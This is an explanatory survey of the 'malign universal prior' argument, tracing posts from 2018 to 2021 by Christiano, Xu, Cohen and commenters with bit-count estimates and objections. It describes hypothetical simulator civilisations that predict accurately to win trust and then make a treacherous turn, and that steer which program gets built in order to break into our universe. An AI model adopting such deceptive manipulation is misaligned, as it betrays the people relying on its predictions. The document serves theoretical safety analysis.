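Finally, the sceptic argued that important strings must come from simple processes, since processes that take many bits to specify are rare and so less useful to predict. The defender replied that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, and the sceptic said they now saw the point. This is a good answer to the claim that importance implies simplicity, but it doesn't settle whether importance itself has a short description, as step 6 requires.

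### The lexical update

The January 2020 post divides the anthropic update of step 5 into an importance update and a lexical update. Simulators make the importance update when they imitate only data used in important decisions. They make the lexical update when they favour inductors whose universal machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description.

Suppose that inductors use eight different machines equally often, and that the simulators' universe takes 30 bits to describe on machine A and 50 bits on each of the others. If the simulators divide their effort equally, one eighth of it goes to imitating data seen by users of A, which reduces their weight in those users' priors by a factor of eight, or 3 bits. If they imitate only that data, they regain the 3 bits. They lose their influence over users of the other machines, but their influence over each of those groups was already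 about a million times smaller.

There are infinitely many universal machines, so the saving could be much larger than 3 bits. An agentless rival would need bits to describe machine A, as in step 6, whereas the simulators can examine their own universe and work out which machines give it a short description. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist quotes Xu's later version of the idea, in which the simulators should look for a universe whose version of the prior gives their own universe a very short description.

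The January 2020 post describes an initial expectation that a loss would roughly cancel this gain. In the post's version of step 3, simulators want to control other simple universes, and which universes are simple depends on the machine. Civilisations that are simple on A would care about universes that are simple on A. If our universe is simple on another machine, B, but complicated on A, they would have less reason to influence anyone here.

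Christiano replied in the comments that he still tentatively believed in the lexical update. If the inductor uses A, the intended program also runs on A, so it too needs the extra bits to describe our universe on A. It then has to pick out someone who makes important predictions, someone who uses A to make them, and this particular inductor. The simulators need bits only for the universe and for picking out this inductor.

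The author reworked the comparison and accepted his conclusion. The new version grants the agentless rival a short search program. Given two machines, this program lists every place where someone uses one of them as a universal prior, weighted by the effect on universes that are simple on the other. Invented figures show where the difference arises:

| Cost in bits on machine A | Agentless program | Simulator program |
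|---|---|---|
| Search program, or simulated universe and its channel | 30 | 30 |
| Describing B, which fixes whose decisions count as important | 40 | 40 |
| Describing A | 60 | 0 |
| Picking out this inductor | 170 | 170 |
| Total | 300 | 240 |

The simulators lead by 60 bits, or odds of about 10^18 to 1, entirely because of the description of A in its own language. The lead would disappear if their universe and channel took 90 bits instead of 30. The example assumes, in the rival's favor, that a 30-bit search program exists, which nobody has shown. Even before Christiano's reply, the author thought the prior was probably malign because such a program would be hard to keep short.

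### What remained without an estimate

The January 2020 post gives a rough estimate of the intended program's length. The physical laws would probably take a few hundred bits, but a program that also specified a location, an input method and a set of Everett branches (the parallel histories of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics) would probably take more than 10,000.

Most of those 10,000 bits may not help the simulators, because they avoid only the part that the importance and lexical updates save. If the simulated universe is as simple as ours, the simulators win only if that saving exceeds the bits needed for the channel plus the bits lost because they may not try or may guess the channel wrong. With the 50-bit saving in the defender's illustration, a one-in-1,000 chance of trying and a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing correctly would leave about 30 bits for the channel.

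None of the three posts gives an estimate of the saving for an actual data stream, or of how long a program for a universe with life and a usable channel would be on an actual machine. The doubt raised in July 2018 about whether anyone would use the true prior could lower the chance of an attempt to influence it a little or a lot, and nobody in these discussions estimated how much.

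## The October 2020 restatement: examples, objections and replies

The posts of 2018 and January 2020 assumed that readers already knew Christiano's argument. In October 2020, Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explained it from the beginning. Xu wrote that very little of the content was original, but he added examples, a rough estimate in bytes of the length of a simulator program, and replies to five objections. Four of the objections had come up in June 2018, in a post of early criticisms or in the comments below it, where Christiano answered them.

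### A detour that shortens the program

Xu opens with an invented programming language, python^10. Its interpreter deletes every letter and digit outside quoted text that does not appear ten times in a row, and replaces each run of ten with a single copy. It then runs the result as ordinary Python. To use the command *print*, a programmer has to write each letter ten times.

Python also has a command, *exec*, that runs quoted text as code. Quoted text is exempt from the tenfold repetition, so a programmer can write *exec* with its letters repeated and put an ordinary Python program inside quotation marks. A program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters written directly and 66 with *exec*. The saving grows quickly with longer programs. If a program has 200 letters and digits outside its quoted text, they take up 2,000 characters written directly but only 244 with *exec*, including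 the command itself, its brackets and its quotation marks.

Nearly all of the shortest programs in python^10 therefore go through *exec*. Even if python^10 had a security property that ordinary Python lacks, these programs would not have it, because they would do all their work in ordinary Python. Without *exec*, the shortest way to write a sufficiently complicated program would be to write an interpreter for a terser language and then write the program in that language.

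Xu applies this to his example of predicting what a person types. Three of the programs he considers simulate the typist's surroundings, the Earth and our whole universe, respectively. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation. If the other universe is simpler than ours, this program could be the shortest of the four, as the *exec* version is the shortest in python^10. The other universe's inhabitants may have different values from ours, and they could alter their simulation to change the prediction.

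Anyone can count the characters on both routes in python^10, but nobody can do so for the fourth program, so the analogy shows only that an indirect route is sometimes shorter.

One reader asked how the simulators could both predict and control what happens. They wondered whether we partly exist in the simulators' universe, or whether the simulators predict accurately to gain our trust and then slip in false predictions. Another commenter thought both readings were possible. The first suits UDASSA, a theory in which the universal prior measures how likely one is to find oneself in a given situation, and the second suits someone who uses the prior only as a good way to predict. Xu's main exposition doesn't describe the second scenario, known as a treacherous turn, which comes up only in his reply to an objection.

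Xu illustrates control over an output with a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could decide what it prints by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, so people who wanted to influence the prior would look for shorter rules. In the Game of Life, Xu would try to control the region around the first live cells, which he thinks are simpler to pick out than others.

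Xu's example of a decision worth influencing is which program to write and run next. Beings in another universe could steer the choice towards a program that shares their values, or one that contains the beings themselves, which would let them "break into" our universe.

### One universe among many

Xu says the argument is closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all universes. The prior is malign if there is one simple universe whose consequentialists want to influence ours, even if most other universes are too complicated or their inhabitants are not interested. That universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

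The prior includes every program, so the claim matters only if a program below a certain length produces such a universe. The claim therefore still requires counting bits.

Xu also estimates how much the simulators gain by being selective. He starts from a "no free lunch" theorem, which he takes to mean that no method predicts better than the universal prior across all possible distributions over strings. Simulators therefore cannot predict well everywhere, but they can give up accuracy in universes they do not care about to gain accuracy in those they do. In a later review of the post, John Wentworth argued that the prior's guarantees are stronger than this theorem suggests.

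Xu estimates each part of the anthropic update. For the lexical update, he guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that favours the simulators, which saves 20 to 30 bits. For the importance update, he guesses "conservatively" that one decision in 1,000 is important, which saves another ten bits, for a total of 30 to 40. He says he is not sure of the first figure, and he derives neither. The figures may leave out the saving from ignoring rocks, dust and other sources that inform no decision, and that saving could be larger.

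Xu concludes from these guesses that simulators quite likely control a non-trivial fraction of the prior at an important decision. But a 40-bit saving supports that conclusion only if the rest of the simulator program is less than 40 bits longer than the corresponding parts of the intended program.

### Sixteen bytes and a megabyte

For the length of a simulator program, Xu uses the Game of Life as an example and adds three parts:

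- **The rules.** The shortest of the programs he cites takes 6 bytes, and a friend who plays code golf told him it contains closer to 4 bytes of information.
- **The starting pattern.** Xu thinks a pattern that leads to intelligent life could fit in a square of 8 by 8 cells. At one bit per cell, that is 64 bits, or 8 bytes.
- **The sampling rule.** An instruction to read a certain cell once every so many steps would take no more than 2 bytes, he thinks, because the programmer can choose whichever large number is easiest to specify.

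The total is 16 bytes with the 6-byte program, or 14 with his friend's correction. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe of consequentialists.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Xu, who says he is not an expert, offers two reference points. The smallest pattern known to grow forever in the Game of Life has 10 cells, and a 12-cell pattern copies itself in HighLife, a variant with slightly different rules. Neither growth nor copying is evolution, and intelligence requires much more. An 8-by-8 square can be filled in about 18 billion billion ways, and nobody has shown that any of them leads to life.

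Xu uses the smallest figure for the rules because of the lexical update. With the 96-byte version, the total becomes 106 bytes.

Xu then compares these lengths with the information an inductor has when it makes an important decision, which he puts at a megabyte (about a million bytes) or more. The inductor's observations show that somebody is using the universal prior, that the decision is important, and that the prior uses a particular machine. Programs that survive conditioning on this information must be at least that long. A program that uses 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe a universe therefore has almost a million left to specify further properties that make the inhabitants more likely to want to influence this particular decision.

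Xu's estimate of a megabyte is hard to reconcile with his earlier guesses of ten bits for the importance of the decision and 20 to 30 for a favourable choice of machine. Specifying the exact machine might take more, but most of the eight million bits would still have to come from the fact that someone is using the prior at all. He acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with the estimate.

Even if the megabyte figure is right, it does not favour the simulators. A commenter pointed out that they compete with the "true" explanation, which describes our universe and where to find the data in it, not with the raw data. Xu replied that he had meant the length of the shortest program that prints the data. But that length is a minimum for every program that prints the data, including the intended one. Another commenter added that Earth's complexity is irrelevant to the comparison because it also appears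 in the simulators' distribution over the strings they imitate.

As before, the two programs' relative weight depends on the difference between their lengths. Even if both are about a megabyte long, a program 1,000 bytes longer than the other has only 2^−8,000 of the other's weight.

Suppose our physical laws take 300 bits, in line with the January 2020 post's guess of a few hundred, and the simulators save 40 bits, the top of the range that Xu's two guesses imply. The simulators are then ahead if their universe and channel take fewer than 340 bits.

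| Simulated universe and channel | Bits | Simulators' position |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes, with the 6-byte rules | 128 | 212 bits ahead |
| 42 bytes, with the 32-byte rules | 336 | 4 bits ahead |
| 106 bytes, with the 96-byte rules | 848 | 508 bits behind |
| 1,000 bytes, the top of Xu's range | 8,000 | 7,660 bits behind |

Xu's range therefore runs from almost complete control by the simulators to almost none. The table doesn't deduct anything for the chance that the inhabitants never try or that they guess the channel wrong. It also fixes the length of our laws at 300 bits, although that length changes with the machine too.

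Another commenter estimated the limits of a direct search through programs. If every atom in the universe checked one program per Planck time, an extremely short unit used in physics, the search would cover about 10^250 programs before the universe ran down, enough to reach programs of about 800 bits, or 100 bytes. The commenter thought this significantly weakened or changed some of the argument's implications. Such a search would reach Xu's 16-byte universe but never a program of a million bytes, whether honest or malign.

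### Channels that the inhabitants cannot reach

The first two objections concern the output channel. Humans could not send a signal to most of our universe, so a simple rule for reading bits from it will probably read a place they cannot influence. In the Game of Life, a simple rule might read one cell starting at the first step, long before any inhabitants exist to control it.

The June 2018 post had made a similar point about unnatural output channels. Christiano replied that the intended program has the same problem, since a camera does not start recording at the beginning of time either. He thought the comparison depended on whether the channels that simulators control are simpler than "the bits that go into a camera", and he found it hard to see how the camera's bits could be simpler.

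The post's author answered that Christiano's argument needed a strong asymmetry, because specifying the channel accounts for nearly all of the intended program's length. Christiano replied that the simulators benefit from the anthropic update as well as from the simplest available channel. If that update were small, the simpler channel would be their only advantage.

Xu repeats the reply that other programs face the same difficulty and adds that a program can specify a late starting time in a few bits. Only some late times have such short descriptions, but the simulators can work out which ones do and be ready at those times.

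Xu's second objection is that the channel might be too fast to control. A simple rule might read a cell at every step, and no civilisation could simulate the Earth and set that cell to the right value in one step. Xu answers that the inhabitants could finish the simulation first and broadcast the results later. Christiano had said in 2018 that simulators could run the computation once and then send the bits over many channels. Xu concedes that in some universes the laws of physics may prevent anyone from changing a cell arbitrarily at every step. The inhabitants would then use the simplest channel they could control, and each extra bit needed to describe it would halve their weight in the prior.

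### What the attempt costs, and whether anyone would pay

The inhabitants of a simulated universe have to care about running time even though the universal prior ignores it. The June 2018 post's author argued in the comments that the large amount of simulation needed to find users of the prior would gain them only "a pretty measly influence" over our beliefs. They might prefer to use their computers for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

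Christiano agreed that the question was complicated and that his post had not argued for an answer. He thought the search through possible universes would be easy enough. The difficult cases are those where an exact simulation of history greatly improves prediction but takes a great deal of computation. Suppose the inductor's data contain 1,000 bits that depend on small accidents of the past. The intended program, which runs the real history, gets them right automatically, apart from any quantum randomness, which both programs have to encode. Simulators who can only guess these bits lose a factor of 2^1,000 in probability, far more than the 212-bit lead in the most favourable row of the table. Christiano accepted that for this reason the actual prior, conditioned on real data, could be benign.

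He did not think this would help people who build agents that reason approximately about the universal prior, since such an agent could not tell exact histories from inexact ones any better than the simulators could. He also noted that small universes need not have the computing power to run the simulation, as long as some very large universes do and some of their inhabitants care about small ones.

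Xu gives much the same answer, saying that the amount of resources required is an empirical question and that using a fixed amount may be worthwhile because it can give influence over many universes. He also accepts that sensitivity to precise historical data would increase the resources required.

Several commenters doubted the motive. One asked why beings inside the prior would care about our universe. Xu asked whether the commenter wouldn't want to fill another universe with people living happy lives. The commenter replied that influencing the prior is a very indirect way to help, unlike buying malaria nets, and would be low on even an altruist's list of priorities. Xu agreed that it was not high on his own list, but he expected that beings who control most of their universe would eventually do most of the things on theirs.

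Another commenter objected that nobody would devote a civilisation to changing an output that no one will read until the civilisation is gone. Xu replied that the inhabitants can care about what happens after they die, may need to do the computation only once, and need only realise that their universe is computable, without believing that anyone is simulating it. These replies make the motive easier to imagine but don't give a probability for it.

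### Whether malign programs must be longer

The next objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then gives false predictions must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because it must contain all of the second program plus an instruction to switch. A commenter argued this in the June 2018 thread. Christiano answered that, by the same reasoning, simulating the whole universe would have to take a longer program than simulating only the Earth as it was in 1997, since the first simulation includes the second.

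When the commenter persisted, Christiano pointed out that the program only runs a simple cellular automaton and reads one location. It has no instruction to switch, and the switch happens because the inhabitants decide on it. The commenter reread Christiano's original post and no longer saw any obvious holes.

Xu makes the same reply, and it answers the objection as stated. The objection is correct about a different kind of program, such as the intended program with an added instruction to reverse its output after a billion bits. That instruction would take extra bits, perhaps a few dozen, so the modified program would have much less weight than the original. The simulators avoid this penalty only if their universe and channel can be specified in few enough bits, which the reply does not establish.

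### Whether rival simulators cancel out

One objection is that if many civilisations try to influence the same decision, they will probably want different things, and their efforts might cancel. Each could foresee this and not bother. Christiano had answered a version of this in 2018. He argued that if few civilisations are trying, the prior is benign, so each newcomer can gain a lot of influence. If so many are trying that the rewards are small, then manipulators already hold most of the weight.

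For example, suppose the intended program and each civilisation's program have equal weight, and full control of a decision is worth 100 times the resources an attempt uses. Civilisations gain by joining until 99 have joined. Each then has one hundredth of the control and just breaks even, and the intended program also has only one hundredth. The calculation assumes that the civilisations' programs start out about as short as the intended one, which is the disputed point.

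Xu's first reply is that the prior penalises longer programs exponentially, so one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given version of the prior. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions, so very few that are simple enough to matter may care about a given decision.

Xu's second reply considers 100 universes with equal influence and different preferences. Each could exert influence with a probability of 1 percent, which Xu says would give every universe a hundredth of the resources on average. That is right if a single shared lottery picks which universe acts. If each universe draws independently, there is a 37 percent chance that none acts, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. Even if those that act together share control equally, each universe can expect only about 0.63 percent of the resources.

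Xu appeals to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, to explain why none of the simulators would cheat by acting every time. He also mentions acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate each work out what bargain the other would accept. Christiano had also expected simulators to agree on compromise values, but called this a minority view. Without such coordination, the simulators could still distort predictions, though the result might not serve any of them.

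A commenter asked how simulators could know which way to push a prediction, since identical copies of their universe might be running for users with different questions. The commenter found the idea "less like malign and more like blindly mischievous". Xu answered that the simulators could pick one possible user at random, since even a one-in-100 chance of gaining something is better than none.

### Xu's speculative additions

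In an addendum that he labels highly experimental, Xu considers a defence in which the user chooses the reference machine by a rule that depends on very precise historical data. Simulators who could not reproduce that history would not know which machine to prepare for, and no civilisation would have the large advantage that the anthropic update gives. Xu notes that this defence assumes that precise histories are difficult to simulate and that simulators in different universes cannot coordinate. By his estimates, hiding the machine would remove 20 to 30 bits of the advantage. The ten bits from focusing on important decisions would remain if simulators could still identify those decisions.

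He also suggests that humanity's reasoning is evidence of how others reason. If people conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to use it, civilisations elsewhere may do the same, and then nobody has a reason to manipulate it. This argument fails if some universes do not notice the problem or cannot coordinate. In a universe with enormous computing power, someone might start using a close approximation of the prior to make decisions as soon as anyone discovers it. The outcome is also unstable, which Xu doesn't discuss, because if nobody manipulates the prior, it becomes safe to use, and its users give others a reason to manipulate it again.

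Simulators who take over another universe could use it to influence the prior further. Xu thinks this recursion might have a strong cumulative effect or none, and that in the limit the simplest consequentialists might hold most of the influence over any given version of the prior. The gain is limited because the prior penalizes description length exponentially. A captured universe whose description is 100 bits longer than the captors' own adds only about one part in 10^30 to their weight.

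Xu adds that some beings might value accurate prediction for its own sake, even when a decision is unimportant. He speculates that they might also want to make our universe more predictable, but warns that guesses about such preferences are likely to go wrong. He also mentions a "hail mary" that Christiano had suggested for a desperate humanity, in which people would use the universal prior to construct a utility function that controls the entire future. Because this decision would be extremely important, the resulting function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe.

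Xu also adds a discussion of the speed prior as a possible remedy. He ends the main post by conceding that the argument might not matter in the real world, because the universal prior is difficult to compute. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy disputes that the problem is specific to the universal prior.

### How many simulators for each user

Some of the strongest criticism under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* came from the commenter Veedrac, who argued that Xu had paid too little attention to conditioning on everything the inductor has observed. In Xu's argument, the inhabitants of a small number of simple universes try to manipulate a much larger number of complicated ones. Veedrac objected that if they try to interfere with as many as possible, they "run out of room".

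There are fewer than 2^201 programs of 200 bits or less, and each prints one output. If there are 2^300 possible data streams, these programs can match fewer than one in 2^99 of them. The prior therefore cannot be malign in Xu's way for every inductor. Simulators can succeed only by choosing a small set of targets, as Christiano and Xu say they would, and the set must be small enough to offset the length of their program.

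Veedrac also objected that most attempts at manipulation would miss their targets, and that a civilisation with enough computing power to try would have better uses for it. Veedrac further argued that if the shortest program containing someone's predictions really is an attempt to manipulate that person, then the shortest program containing the person probably is too, so it would be right for the inductor to give that possibility serious weight.

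A later review cited Veedrac's comment and doubted the argument. The reviewer observed that quantities are hard to compare in verbal arguments, and wanted to know how many universes full of consequentialists there are among programs below one length, and how many people who use the universal prior for decisions there are among programs below another. None of the objections Xu anticipated deals with these numbers, and the reviewer asked for at least an attempt to estimate them.

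A participant in the June 2018 thread had already suggested a way to compare the two. Let *f* be the simulators' share of the prior, and *a* the share held by honest programs that output the data used in some important application of the prior. If the simulators divide their weight among those data streams in the same proportions as the honest programs do, the ratio of simulator weight to honest weight is *f*/*a* on every stream. With *f* at 2^−30 and *a* at 2^−100, the simulators lead by 70 bits. If *f* is instead 2^−128, the weight of a single 16-byte program, they trail by 28 bits. The participant thought *f* was probably much larger than *a*, but noted that the argument does not account for the simulators' limited computing power.

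The sceptic in that exchange distinguished a weak form of the argument from a strong one. In the weak form, simulators concentrate on universes that can support intelligent life, which they could plausibly do. In the strong form, they find exactly the universes in which someone uses the prior and gives the simulators control. To do that, they would have to solve something like the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program ever stops. The strong form saves more bits, but it needs computing power that the simulators may not have.

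The later reviewer remarked that the simulators and the users might even live in the same universes, because both need room for enormous computations. The length of the universe's description would then cancel out of *f*/*a*, and the ratio would depend on how often a simple rule for reading bits hits a channel that willing simulators control, compared with how often it hits the data of someone making an important decision with the prior. If one rule in 1,000 hits such a channel and one in 2^100 hits such data, the simulators lead by about 90 bits.

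## Could simulators control the output? The 2021 exchange in bits

In 2021, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, published a long reply to the 2016 post, and Christiano answered him in the comments. Their exchange is the most detailed attempt to put a number on each step of the argument. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* had dealt with channels that the inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot reach or cannot change fast enough. Cohen raised a more basic difficulty with step 4. He argued that the inhabitants cannot know which channel is the real one, however much of their universe they control, and concluded that malign programs do not make up most of the universal prior.

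### A world on a work tape

Cohen described the setting more exactly than Christiano had, using a Turing machine with several tapes. The machine has a read-only input tape that supplies random bits, a write-only output tape where it prints its string, and work tapes that it can read and rewrite any number of times. A table of rules governs each step, as in a one-tape machine, but each rule contains instructions for every tape.

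A simulated universe and its inhabitants are a pattern on the machine's work tapes. The machine never reads its own output, so what it prints does not affect that pattern, and the inhabitants cannot learn what is on the output tape from anything they observe. Even if one work tape happened to hold an exact copy of the output, the inhabitants would have no sign of it.

Given random input, a machine of this kind defines a probability distribution over output strings. Cohen treated the universal prior as a mixture of these distributions, giving each number of states a fixed share of the weight and dividing that share equally among the machines with that many states. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes that a random program generates our world and derives a similar two-stage picture, in which one draw selects a universe and another selects what happens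 in it. Cohen had already used a prior based on the number of states in an earlier version of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a design for an AI system that would not seek power in the long run. He adopted it there after Christiano pointed out that Cohen's original prior behaved very strangely over finite times.

### What the inhabitants could know

Cohen allowed the inhabitants one clue, their own existence. They might suppose that someone in another world is running many machines and stopping any whose output differs from real data by even one bit. If so, their own machine's output has matched the data so far, and the data come from a world that contains computers. Cohen thought they could learn nothing more.

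He also argued that the inhabitants should guess that the output depends on the most complicated features of their world, such as the way their society develops. A machine that still has a lot of weight after much data is probably one of the simplest that print those data. If the data came from a simple region of the universe, a much simpler machine with no civilisation in it could print them too. In Christiano's version, a few enthusiasts could take over an unimportant corner of the universe while everyone else ignored them, but in Cohen's they would have to reshape things that the whole society cares about.

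This inference works for a region that the inhabitants leave alone. But if they fill a simple location with a long, complicated message, a machine that doesn't simulate them may have no short way to print it. Christiano had this case in mind, where a simple location holds data that only a civilisation explains.

Cohen argued that the inhabitants could at most make their own world develop in the way they would like outsiders to expect the outside world to develop. Inhabitants who wanted outsiders to believe that virtue pays, or that nuclear waste is easy to store cheaply, could try to make it true in their own world. He thought most would prefer to change nothing, since their output has matched the data without any help from them. A treacherous turn would be suicidal, because the people outside would stop the simulation at the first wrong bit. Inhabitants who wanted to go on existing would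 far outnumber those willing to risk their existence on one false prediction.

A program could get around the lack of evidence by tying the output to one special location and giving the inhabitants a superstitious belief that this location mattered. The output would have to depend on the location in exactly the way they expected. Cohen thought such a program was possible but long.

### The best channel against one camera

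Christiano admitted that his 2016 post had been unclear and told a story in which our descendants are the simulators. They spread through the universe and discover that a Turing machine with 22 states describes all of physics. By then they have simulated enormous numbers of other civilisations and know which models of computation those civilisations use. Perhaps one in a million uses something equivalent to a Turing machine. Our descendants don't find small Turing machines profound, so they take the discovery as a clue that their universe may be included in somebody's universal prior. Over a billion billion years, they use a tiny fraction of their resources to influence the people who use such priors.

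Our descendants cannot see the output tape, so they never find out whether they have influenced it. But they can list the ways a machine running their physics might produce output. Most of these channels are beyond their control. Some, for instance, have been printing since the universe began. Others print only under conditions that have never occurred naturally, or only at extremely late times. Our descendants prepare for as many of these as they can by running particle experiments at unprecedented energies, arranging matter in clumps the size of stars and building vast numbers of cameras.

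Christiano conceded that simulators control only a tiny fraction of the possible channels. But the channels that read from one particular camera on Earth are also a tiny fraction, and his test is which fraction is larger. As an illustration, he supposed that 2^−1000 of the ways to add an output rule to our physics read from a given camera, while 2^−600 read from the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could stage. The civilisation's channel would then have 2^400 times the camera's weight. This 400-bit advantage would still be reduced by the bits for the chance that the civilisation tries, and for singling out this camera's data among all the streams it imitates.

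Those two figures are invented. Christiano expected a large gap because of what the two kinds of rule have to describe. If physics turned out to be the Game of Life, a data file on Earth would be a pattern of magnetisation on a moving hard drive, spread over a huge number of cells, and a rule that reads it would have to find the drive, follow it and decode it. A civilisation that knew its physics could write the same data into a single cell over successive steps. It could also repeat the data in many places, or put them in the region where the initial pattern was. Christiano challenged Cohen to find any plausible rule for reading a camera that Christiano could not beat with a simpler rule for reading something the civilisation controls.

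Christiano named one consideration that reduces the simulators' advantage. They act much later in history than the people who built the camera, when far more is going on in the universe, so a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read from it" has more structures to choose among. He thought the effect was small. In one comment he called the simulators' advantage huge and hardly uncertain, and in another he said his conclusion was tentative and that new considerations could overturn it. He also said that his 2016 post had emphasised simple locations too much, compared with other kinds of channel and with the number of channels a civilisation could serve.

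### Guessing the output rules

Cohen's prior is symmetric between 0 and 1. For every machine that writes a 1 on the output tape in a certain situation, there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0 there and is otherwise identical. Both run the same universe, whose inhabitants make the same decisions. Cohen argued that the inhabitants therefore cannot control the output, since they cannot tell which machine they are in.

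Christiano replied that the symmetry halves the weights of both the simulator program and the intended program, because the intended program also has a counterpart that prints the camera's bits reversed. So the ratio of the two weights stays the same.

The twin machines also don't cancel each other's predictions. Suppose an inductor has seen 0110 and the simulators want it to expect a 1 next. They send 01101 in photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the machine decodes the frequencies as they assumed, it prints 01101. Its twin prints 10010, which conflicts with the inductor's data at the first bit, so the inductor rules it out and is left with the prediction the simulators wanted. Having to guess the code gives the simulators a one-bit penalty.

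Cohen then considered all the rules together. A machine with ten states, two symbols, one input tape and two work tapes has 80 rules, one for each state and each combination of the three symbols it reads. If each rule can write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, there are 3^80 possible sets of output instructions, or about 10^38. Specifying one takes about 127 bits. Even if the inhabitants know everything else about their machine, the inequality that Christiano had used in step 5 implies that no method of guessing can do better than this on average.

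Christiano accepted the mathematics but thought it did not affect the outcome. None of those 3^80 sets of instructions reads a camera. A machine that does needs many more states, so the intended program also needs many bits to specify its output. The inhabitants can ignore any instructions they cannot use, and can serve many of the others at once. He thought the useful comparison was still between the best channels they can control and one camera.

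Cohen also argued that beings who don't know which channel is real have less reason to try to control the output, because they can expect to gain less than they would on average if they knew. A gambler choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1 doesn't toss a coin and then act as if the uncertain option were sure to give 1. Cohen thought Christiano's simulators did the equivalent, guessing at each difficult point and then treating the guess as knowledge. In his view, their success would depend mostly on chance and little on their civilisation's rationality.

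The two then tried to locate their disagreement with a simpler case. Cohen asked about inhabitants who care only that the next output bit is a 1. Christiano agreed that they cannot increase the total probability of strings that start with 1, or change any other property that depends on treating 0 and 1 differently. But they only need the inductor's data followed by a 1 to outweigh the same data followed by a 0, and they can work out what those data are.

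Cohen later wrote that he had been wrong to treat the inhabitants as completely ignorant of the output. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their universe, their machine's output becomes somewhat more likely to contain it, because the output probably has a short description relative to their world. He still thought their control was extremely limited and imprecise, and that if they had to concentrate on a few targets to achieve anything, we would probably not be among them.

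Together, these concessions refute the strongest version of the output-tape objection. The inhabitants can influence the output despite their ignorance, because the prior assigns some weight to machines that read whatever they wrote. Their ignorance does reduce that influence, and the rest of the exchange was about the size of the reduction in bits.

### A small chance of trying

In Christiano's story, our descendants save resources by trying to influence the prior with only 1 percent probability and doing something else the rest of the time. This lowers the weight of their successful programs by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Cohen objected that the benefit falls along with the resources spent. If you won't pay 100 dollars for a pair of shoes, a 1 percent chance of buying them at that price lowers your average spending to one dollar, but you get the shoes only one time in 100.

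Christiano answered that influence over a prediction is not proportional to weight. Suppose the simulators have 1,000 times the weight of the intended program when they always act. They then hold 99.9 percent of the weight between the two. If they act half the time, the odds fall to 500 to 1, and they still hold 99.8 percent. In general, with odds of *R* to 1 and a probability *p* of acting, their share is

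*pR* / (*pR* + 1)

If the simulators act with a probability of 1 percent, the odds are 10 to 1 in their favor and their share is about 91 percent. They keep most of their influence while using, on average, a hundredth of the resources. They lose their majority only if they act less than one time in 1,000. If their program is *X* bits shorter than the intended one, they need to act in only about one of every 2^*X* cases to match its weight.

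This reply works only if the simulators already have much more weight than the intended program. If the two start with equal weight, acting 1 percent of the time reduces the simulators' share from one half to about 1 percent, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is close to right. Christiano noted two other exceptions, in which many civilisations compete for the same prediction or some third program outweighs the intended one.

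Cohen still did not see how tossing a coin between two policies could be better than both of them. Christiano explained that the simulators care about what somebody in another universe believes about their machine. The probability this person assigns to each possible output is proportional to the simulators' probability of acting. The prediction for the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities, and that ratio hardly changes while the simulators are far ahead.

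The explanation requires the person's beliefs to respond to the simulators' policy. Christiano thought they would respond if the simulators committed themselves early, if the simulators were predictable enough for the person to anticipate them, or if the person could simulate them exactly with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the device. He accepted that without some such connection, the simulators cannot influence anyone's beliefs about them and the whole project fails.

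### Reasoned about, not run

Cohen's warning about suicide assumed that somebody is running the simulators' machine and will switch it off at the first wrong bit. But nobody could run all the machines in the universal prior, and Christiano was thinking of systems that reason about the prior abstractly, for example to estimate what it would predict. On this reading, people elsewhere reason about the simulators without simulating them, so there is no simulation for a wrong prediction to end.

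He also assumed that the output channel has not yet begun to print, just as the intended program does not start printing until somebody has built the camera. Cohen thought most simple machines would start printing long before any inhabitants appeared, so the machine's description would have to include a delay. Commenters in 2018 had discussed the same added description length and proposed a short trigger sequence to start the reading.

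Christiano's clarification avoids the suicide objection but adds the premise that the simulators follow something like functional decision theory, to which Xu had appealed. If nobody runs the simulators' machine, no physical signal passes from their universe to the person making the prediction. The simulators' choice can matter only because that person, in reasoning about them, works out what beings like them would choose. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its acts bring about, so it gives the simulators no obvious reason to devote resources to influencing the prediction.

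Christiano said that neither his post nor Cohen's had addressed this question, and he expected many people to see it as the main point of disagreement. If only a small fraction of agents reason in the required way, the simulators' weight falls accordingly, and if none do, the argument fails.

He also described a middle case, in which the person using the prior might simulate the early history of some civilisations, or of particular individuals or algorithms, to check whether they commit to this kind of manipulation. A commitment made inside such a simulation does affect what that person concludes, so even causal decision theory recommends it. Christiano considered this in some sense the most robust version of the argument. It needs a user with the resources to run the simulation, and a civilisation willing to commit before it knows much about its situation.

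Another participant asked whether enough data would eventually eliminate the simulators anyway. Christiano agreed that it would if they made false predictions, but only after the critical prediction they wanted to influence. The participant suggested that an inductor could collect more data before deciding, and that simulators who expected this would not bother trying. Christiano replied that the simulators could wait too, probably more easily than the inductor could gather data. He accepted the point for users who never face a decision in which one wrong prediction is catastrophic. Each harmful prediction would then reduce the simulators' weight, which would keep the total harm within a reasonable limit.

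### A program without inhabitants

Cohen's other main objection was to step 6, the claim that no rival program is as short. He proposed a program that does the anthropic update directly, much like the agentless rival that Christiano had considered in 2016.

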